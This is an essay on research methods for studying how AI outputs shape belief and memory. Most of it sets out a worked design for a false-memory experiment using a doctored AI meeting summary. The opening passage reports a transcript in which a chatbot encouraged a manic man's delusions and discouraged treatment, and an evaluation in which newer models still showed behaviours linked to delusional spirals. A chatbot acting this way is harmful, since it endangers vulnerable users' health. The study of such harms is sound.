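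*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of chatbots, argues that the existing evidence can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. People have long built new technology into their delusions, and Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 account of patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them. Bergson and colleagues found 28 patients whose delusions involved AI but who had no documented chatbot use, and another 28 whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to have worsened.

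Coincidence alone would produce many cases. If two people in 10,000 have a first psychotic episode each year, whether or not they use AI, then 160,000 of 800 million users would have one each year, and some of them would have been talking to a chatbot for weeks beforehand. But if chatbots raised the risk by 5%, they would cause 8,000 additional episodes a year, and doctors could not tell from individual histories which episodes those were. The sceptics are right that the cases do not prove a causal effect, but the cases also do not show that the effect is small.

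The evidence is strongest on what the chatbots wrote. Shah and Morrin's transcript shows that a widely used chatbot encouraged a manic man's delusions and discouraged treatment. Whatever caused his illness, that is enough reason for doctors to ask patients about chatbots and for developers to change how their models respond.

Researchers can also use such transcripts to test newer models. *DelusionEval* (2026) had current models continue 677 conversation histories from 18 users who had reported delusional spirals, then compared the new replies with the originals. The newer models still showed behaviours associated with the spirals. This comparison measures how chatbots behave towards someone who may be deluded, but it cannot measure the new replies' effect on belief because no user reads them.

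## A worked design for an evaluation that others can check

Suppose a company wants to know whether an AI meeting summary with one wrong detail changes what attendees remember. A study of about 1,160 people could answer the question. The meeting and the results are invented, but published evidence supports many of the design choices.

### The meeting and the four groups

Each participant watches a 15-minute recording in which actors plan a trade fair, and votes in two polls along the way. Halfway through, the team agrees to send the budget to a client on Thursday. With a recording, everyone sees the same meeting, but real attendees may remember more because they speak, take notes and have a stake in the outcome.

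The researchers have an AI model summarise the recording, check the summary for errors, and then edit only the sentence about the budget. A day after the meeting, they randomly assign each participant to one of four groups:

- no summary
- a neutral AI summary, which mentions the budget but not the day
- a misleading AI summary, which is identical except that it gives the day as Tuesday
- the same misleading text, presented as notes by a colleague called Daniel

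For half of each group, the researchers swap the two days, so the team agrees on Tuesday and the misleading text says Thursday. A general tendency to guess one day then can't produce the effect. The rest of the example uses the Thursday version.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Misleading AI summary − neutral AI summary | The effect of the wrong day |
| Neutral AI summary − no summary | The effect of rereading the rest of the meeting |
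| Misleading AI summary − no summary | The effect of a faulty summary instead of none |
| Misleading AI summary − same text from "Daniel" | The effect of the AI label |

The main comparison is between the misleading and neutral AI summaries. An AI wrote both the summaries and the notes attributed to Daniel, so comparing them tests only the effect of the label, as in the car-accident study. To find out whether summaries help on balance, the company would also need a group that reads an accurate summary, and an estimate of how often real summaries contain such errors. If one summary in 20 gave a wrong day, and a wrong day gave one reader in ten a false memory, there would be one false memory for every 200 summaries read.

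### The outcome rule and the questions

Before collecting any data, the researchers publish the rule for their primary outcome, the one on which they will base their main claim:

*A participant has a false memory if, seven days after the meeting, they choose the day given in the misleading summary and say that they remember hearing it in the meeting, clearly or vaguely.*

They apply the same rule to the people who never read a wrong day, which gives the baseline. Everyone answers five questions about the budget, in this order:

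1. **Recall:** When did the team agree to send the budget? (Participants type an answer.)
2. **Choice:** Was it Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday, or don't you know?
3. **Memory:** Do you remember hearing that day in the meeting: clearly, vaguely or not at all?
4. **Belief:** Whether or not you remember it, do you believe the team agreed on that day?
5. **Source:** Where did you come across each of the three days: in the meeting, in something you read afterwards, in both, in neither, or are you not sure?

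Someone who chooses Tuesday and believes it, but doesn't remember hearing it, has a false belief and doesn't count towards the primary outcome. Wednesday appears in neither the meeting nor the summary, so we can use the share of people who choose it to estimate how often people choose a day at random. Participants also answer the same questions about five other decisions, so that the budget doesn't stand out.

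Many people will need the difference between memory and belief explained. The interviewers in *Unringing the bell* used two examples: people believe they were vaccinated as babies but don't remember it, and some adults remember seeing Santa Claus come down the chimney but no longer believe it happened. The interviewers explained this only after revealing the deception. The meeting study needs the explanation earlier, so it should use only the vaccination example, because the Santa example hints that memories can be false.

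The researchers can't tell from these questions whether the summary damaged people's memory of Thursday. For that, they would need a modified recognition test that leaves out Tuesday as an answer option. They could also estimate the influence of demand characteristics by giving some participants hints about the hypothesis.

### The delay and the scoring

Participants read the summary one day after the meeting and take the test six days later, when a real attendee might have to act on the deadline. The summary appears on a web page that closes after one reading, because if participants could keep it, the test would partly measure who looked up the answer. Everyone takes the test only once, because the questions mention Tuesday and could affect answers on a later test.

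A program scores the multiple-choice answers. Two people score the typed answers without knowing which group each participant was in, after a colleague has deleted any mention of a summary or of Daniel. The researchers report how often the two scorers agreed on the budget question alone, since agreement on easier questions could hide disagreement on this one. The analyst sees the groups only as A, B, C and D until the analysis code is final.

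### Whether debriefing removes the false memory

The researchers deceive half of the participants, so they have to correct the error afterwards. Experiments suggest that the correction has to name the error. In *What happens after debriefing?*, Greenspan and Loftus (2021) showed students a video of a theft and used leading questions to suggest that the thief had stolen a camera instead of a wallet and that a woman's grey jacket was red. In the second of two studies, with 439 students, a random third received no debriefing, another third received a typical one explaining that the study had contained false information, and the rest received a longer one that named the false detail about the stolen item.

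About a week later, the misled students took the memory test again. These are the shares who repeated a wrong answer they had given in the first session:

| False detail | No debriefing | Typical debriefing | Longer debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera (named in the longer debriefing) | 76% | 65% | 18% |
| Red jacket (never named) | 77% | 78% | 74% |

Telling students that the camera was false clearly changed their answers, but it may not have restored their memory of the wallet. A student can avoid the camera just by remembering the debriefing. Greenspan and Loftus also argue that the longer debriefing improved the memories of students who had never chosen the camera, citing their increased confidence as evidence. But learning that the camera was false gives students good reason to feel surer of another answer, even if their memory hasn't improved.

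In the follow-up to the Irish mall study, belief disappeared faster than memory. Before the debriefing, 17 people reported a memory of the event and another 64 believed in it without remembering it. Immediately afterwards, 13 people reported a memory, but only eight believed in the event, including four of those 13. Three days later, six of the 101 people who replied reported a memory, and four of the six did not believe it. Belief also fell further than memory in the doctored-video experiment by Clark and colleagues.

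Belief fell within a single conversation, so the passage of time can't explain the drop. But some participants may just have agreed with the interviewer. The later fall in memory reports is harder to interpret because everyone received the debriefing. The follow-up survey asked participants whether they had exaggerated or gone along with the interviewer, and 17% answered "definitely" or "probably yes".

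Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, tested 1,547 people a week after telling them which COVID-19 news stories were fake. Participants rated the fake stories they had seen before as slightly less true than fake stories that were new to them (18.9 against 22.1 out of 100). But they more often claimed to remember the familiar stories from outside the study. For a story about vaccine complications, 7.1% of those who had seen it before claimed this, against 2.1% of those who had not. Some participants may have been remembering the first session without realising it. The debriefing therefore seems to have corrected beliefs well, but some memory of the stories remained. Greene and Murphy also cite a review that found a specific debriefing in fewer than a quarter of recent misinformation papers.

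In the meeting study, the researchers debrief participants by replaying the moment when the team agrees on Thursday and explaining that they, not the AI, changed the day. Three days later, a researcher who has had no contact with the participants asks them the memory and belief questions again, as in the Irish study. A random half of the misled participants answer these questions just before their debriefing instead of three days after it, which provides the comparison that the Irish study lacked. A wrong date for a fictional budget is harmless enough to leave uncorrected until then.

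### How many people the study needs

Suppose a pilot study suggests that 20% of people who read the neutral summary will meet the rule for a false memory. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30%. For two groups of equal size, the number of people in each is approximately:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. So:

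n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.20 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.70] / 0.10² = 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01 ≈ 290

Four groups therefore need about 1,160 people at the final test. Greenspan and Loftus lost about 15% of their participants between the two online sessions of their second study. With similar losses, the researchers would have to recruit about 1,365 people.

The number of people needed per group depends heavily on the size of the effect. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% takes about 1,090 people per group, while a rise to 40% takes only about 80. The baseline matters too, since a rise from 40% to 50% takes about 385. A stricter significance threshold also requires more people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends p < 0.005 for new claims about the impact of AI, which would raise the number from 290 to about 490. Researchers should consider that standard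 if their evaluation could change company policy, but it would make this one about 70% larger.

The formula assumes that participants' answers are independent. If participants attended live meetings in groups of five, answers from the same meeting might be similar because one speaker mumbled or somebody repeated the deadline. With a modest correlation of 0.05 between answers from the same meeting, the study would need 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.2 times as many people.

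Murphy and colleagues made no such calculation for the Irish mall study because their main result was a single percentage, not a difference between groups. They recruited as many people as they could.

### The smallest effect worth detecting

The choice of 10 points needs a justification. It should be the smallest difference that would matter in theory or practice, which researchers call the smallest effect size of interest. Statistical significance does not show that a difference is large enough to matter. With 20,000 people in each group and a baseline of 20%, a difference of only 0.8 points would be significant.

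Riesthuis, Mangiulli and colleagues, in *Expert opinions on the smallest effect size of interest*, asked 41 memory researchers how large an effect must be to matter. One scenario described a misinformation experiment with ten misleading details. Of the 32 who said what difference would matter in practice, seven accepted any significant difference, five wanted at least one detail and nine wanted two or more. The other 11 gave different answers, including 0.5 of a detail and six details. On average, the researchers put a "small" effect at 1.06 details out of ten.

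One detail in ten corresponds to 10 percentage points, so the meeting study is designed to detect what these experts would call a small effect. Their opinion is a useful reference point but a weak justification for choosing that effect size. Riesthuis and colleagues recommend explaining the effect in concrete units and weighing its consequences. In a meeting of ten people, a 10-point effect means that one more person, on average, would falsely remember hearing the wrong deadline. A company could reasonably decide to require corrections to summaries once the effect reached this size. A court might care about a much smaller effect. *Through the Lens of Legal Professionals* describes one way to find out, which is to ask judges and lawyers about hypothetical cases.

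Detecting a 10-point effect is different from showing that the effect is at least 10 points. If the study finds rates of 20% and 30%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 3 to 17 points. This would show that the wrong day had an effect, but possibly one too small to matter to the company. If both rates are 20%, the interval runs from about −7 to 7, which rules out an effect of 10. If the rates are 20% and 25%, it runs from −2 to 12, which is inconclusive because it includes both 0 and 10.

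### Results under three rules

The researchers also report results under a more lenient rule and a stricter one. Each rule includes the conditions of the one above it in the table, so the differences between rows come only from the definition.

| Rule | No summary | Neutral AI summary | Misleading AI summary | Same text from "Daniel" | Misleading − neutral AI summary (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
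| Lenient: chooses Tuesday | 27% | 25% | 48% | 50% | 23 points (15 to 31) |
| Middle: also remembers hearing it, clearly or vaguely | 21% | 20% | 30% | 31% | 10 points (3 to 17) |
| Strict: also typed "Tuesday" before seeing the options, and remembers it clearly | 7% | 6% | 9% | 8% | 3 points (−1 to 7) |

A company worried about missed deadlines should use the lenient result, because 23 more people in 100 would give the wrong day, whatever they remember. The claim that the summary created false memories rests on the 10-point difference. The strict result doesn't rule out clear false memories, because the study would need about 1,200 people per group to reliably detect a rise from 6% to 9%. Under the middle rule, the AI label could have done anything from lowering the rate by about 8 points to raising it by about 6, so the study doesn't show that people treat the two sources alike.

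*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests a template that requires researchers to state what they compared. For this study, the main claim would read: "Among adults recruited online and tested after one week, a misleading AI summary of a recorded meeting raised the rate of false memories of a deadline by 10 percentage points (95% CI 3 to 17), compared with a neutral AI summary."

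### Trying every defensible analysis

Other choices could change the result. The researchers could leave out people who miss the final test, or count them as having no false memory. They could keep or exclude anyone who failed an attention check during the meeting, and choose whether to adjust for age and experience with AI. Combined with the three rules, these choices give 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 analyses. In a multiverse analysis, researchers run and report all 24, but the one they named in advance remains the main result.

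Comparing the 24 analyses shows only whether the conclusion depends on a particular choice. They all use the same people, so agreement among them does not amount to 24 successful experiments. If the eight analyses under the middle rule all give results between 8 and 12 points, then how we handle dropouts and inattentive people hardly affects the result under that rule. The three rules measure different things, so averaging across them would make little sense.

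Some choices don't belong in the set because they undo the random assignment. One is excluding people who barely looked at the summary, since the group without a summary has nobody to exclude for that reason. Excluding people who noticed the error is worse. Only the misleading texts contained an error, and the people who noticed it probably remembered Thursday best, so removing them would inflate the effect.

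Independent analysts may think of choices that the original team missed. *Principles and Guidelines* cites a large project on the social and behavioural sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the same qualitative conclusion as the original, but only 34% closely matched its estimate. Readers can therefore be more confident that an effect exists than they can be about its exact size.

### Repeating the study after the model has gone

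Researchers who replicate a study test the same question with new participants, but they may not be able to use the original AI model because companies often withdraw or update models. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, examined 8,931 mentions of language models in the abstracts of 5,242 papers. For 42% of the mentions, the company had retired the model by the time of publication or was due to retire it within two years. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the 15 models it names were no longer available on 17 August 2026.

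How much this matters depends on what the later team wants to repeat:

| What the later team does | What it needs | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the original summaries to new people | The recording and the saved summaries | Whether the wrong day misleads people again |
| Gives the original prompt to the same model | The recording, the prompt, the settings and the exact version | Whether the model still produces similar summaries |
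| Gives the original prompt to a current model and shows people the unedited result | The recording and the prompt | Whether current summaries contain errors that affect memory |

The main result of the meeting study concerns a fixed text, so others could still repeat the study if the model became unavailable. Chatbot experiments are harder to repeat without the original model, because its replies depend on what each participant writes. The police-chatbot experiment used GPT-4, which OpenAI had scheduled for retirement on 23 October 2026, according to Wolfrath and colleagues. A later team could show people the saved conversations, but those people would be reading someone else's conversation instead of having their own.

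Wolfrath and colleagues recommend naming the exact model version, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" instead of "GPT-4o". Where long-term repeatability matters, they prefer models with downloadable weights, which researchers can archive. A version name alone may not be enough, because a model's behaviour can change under the same name, so *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) advises saving every input and output. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) attempted to reproduce published results and found that studies specifying an exact version were no easier to reproduce than others.

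The later team should also plan for a smaller effect. *Principles and Guidelines* notes that replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half the original size. If the true effect of the wrong day is 5 points, a replication with 290 people per group would probably miss it, and the team would need the 1,090 per group calculated above.

### How often researchers share their materials

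Many studies of people and AI don't publish enough detail for others to repeat them. *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (Pang, Schroeder and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 153 papers from the main conference on human-computer interaction between 2020 and 2024. Of the 146 that involved prompting a language model, 59 (40%) did not release the prompts. About 85% of the 153 papers used or studied OpenAI's closed GPT models, which outsiders cannot archive. In the software engineering studies, more than half reported their prompts, but only a third reported the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. These counts come from related fields, so the rates among experiments on belief and memory could be higher or lower.

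Some teams share much more. Jones and colleagues preregistered all four of their experiments on wrong AI advice and published the data, code and materials. *ChatBench* (2025) released 7,336 answers that people gave with an AI's help, along with the conversations. Researchers can use such data to answer questions the original team did not ask, as happened when the Irish mall transcripts were recoded. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reanalyses three earlier experiments using their public data.

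Researchers can have good reasons to withhold transcripts. Hackenburg and colleagues published the data behind their charity experiment and its companion studies, but released only 24 example conversations. The UK AI Security Institute's policy forbids sharing the rest, because they often contain personal data and because someone could use conversations labelled by their persuasive effect to train a more persuasive model. The published data include measurements taken from the withheld transcripts, so others can check the statistics but not whether the measurements describe the conversations accurately. Approved researchers could check this if they were allowed to read the transcripts on a secure computer.

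The meeting study has neither problem, because the speakers are actors and the summaries differ by only a few words. The researchers can publish the recording, every summary as participants saw it, the prompt and model version, the scoring rules, the anonymous answers and the analysis code. They only need to remove any names or other personal details from the typed answers.
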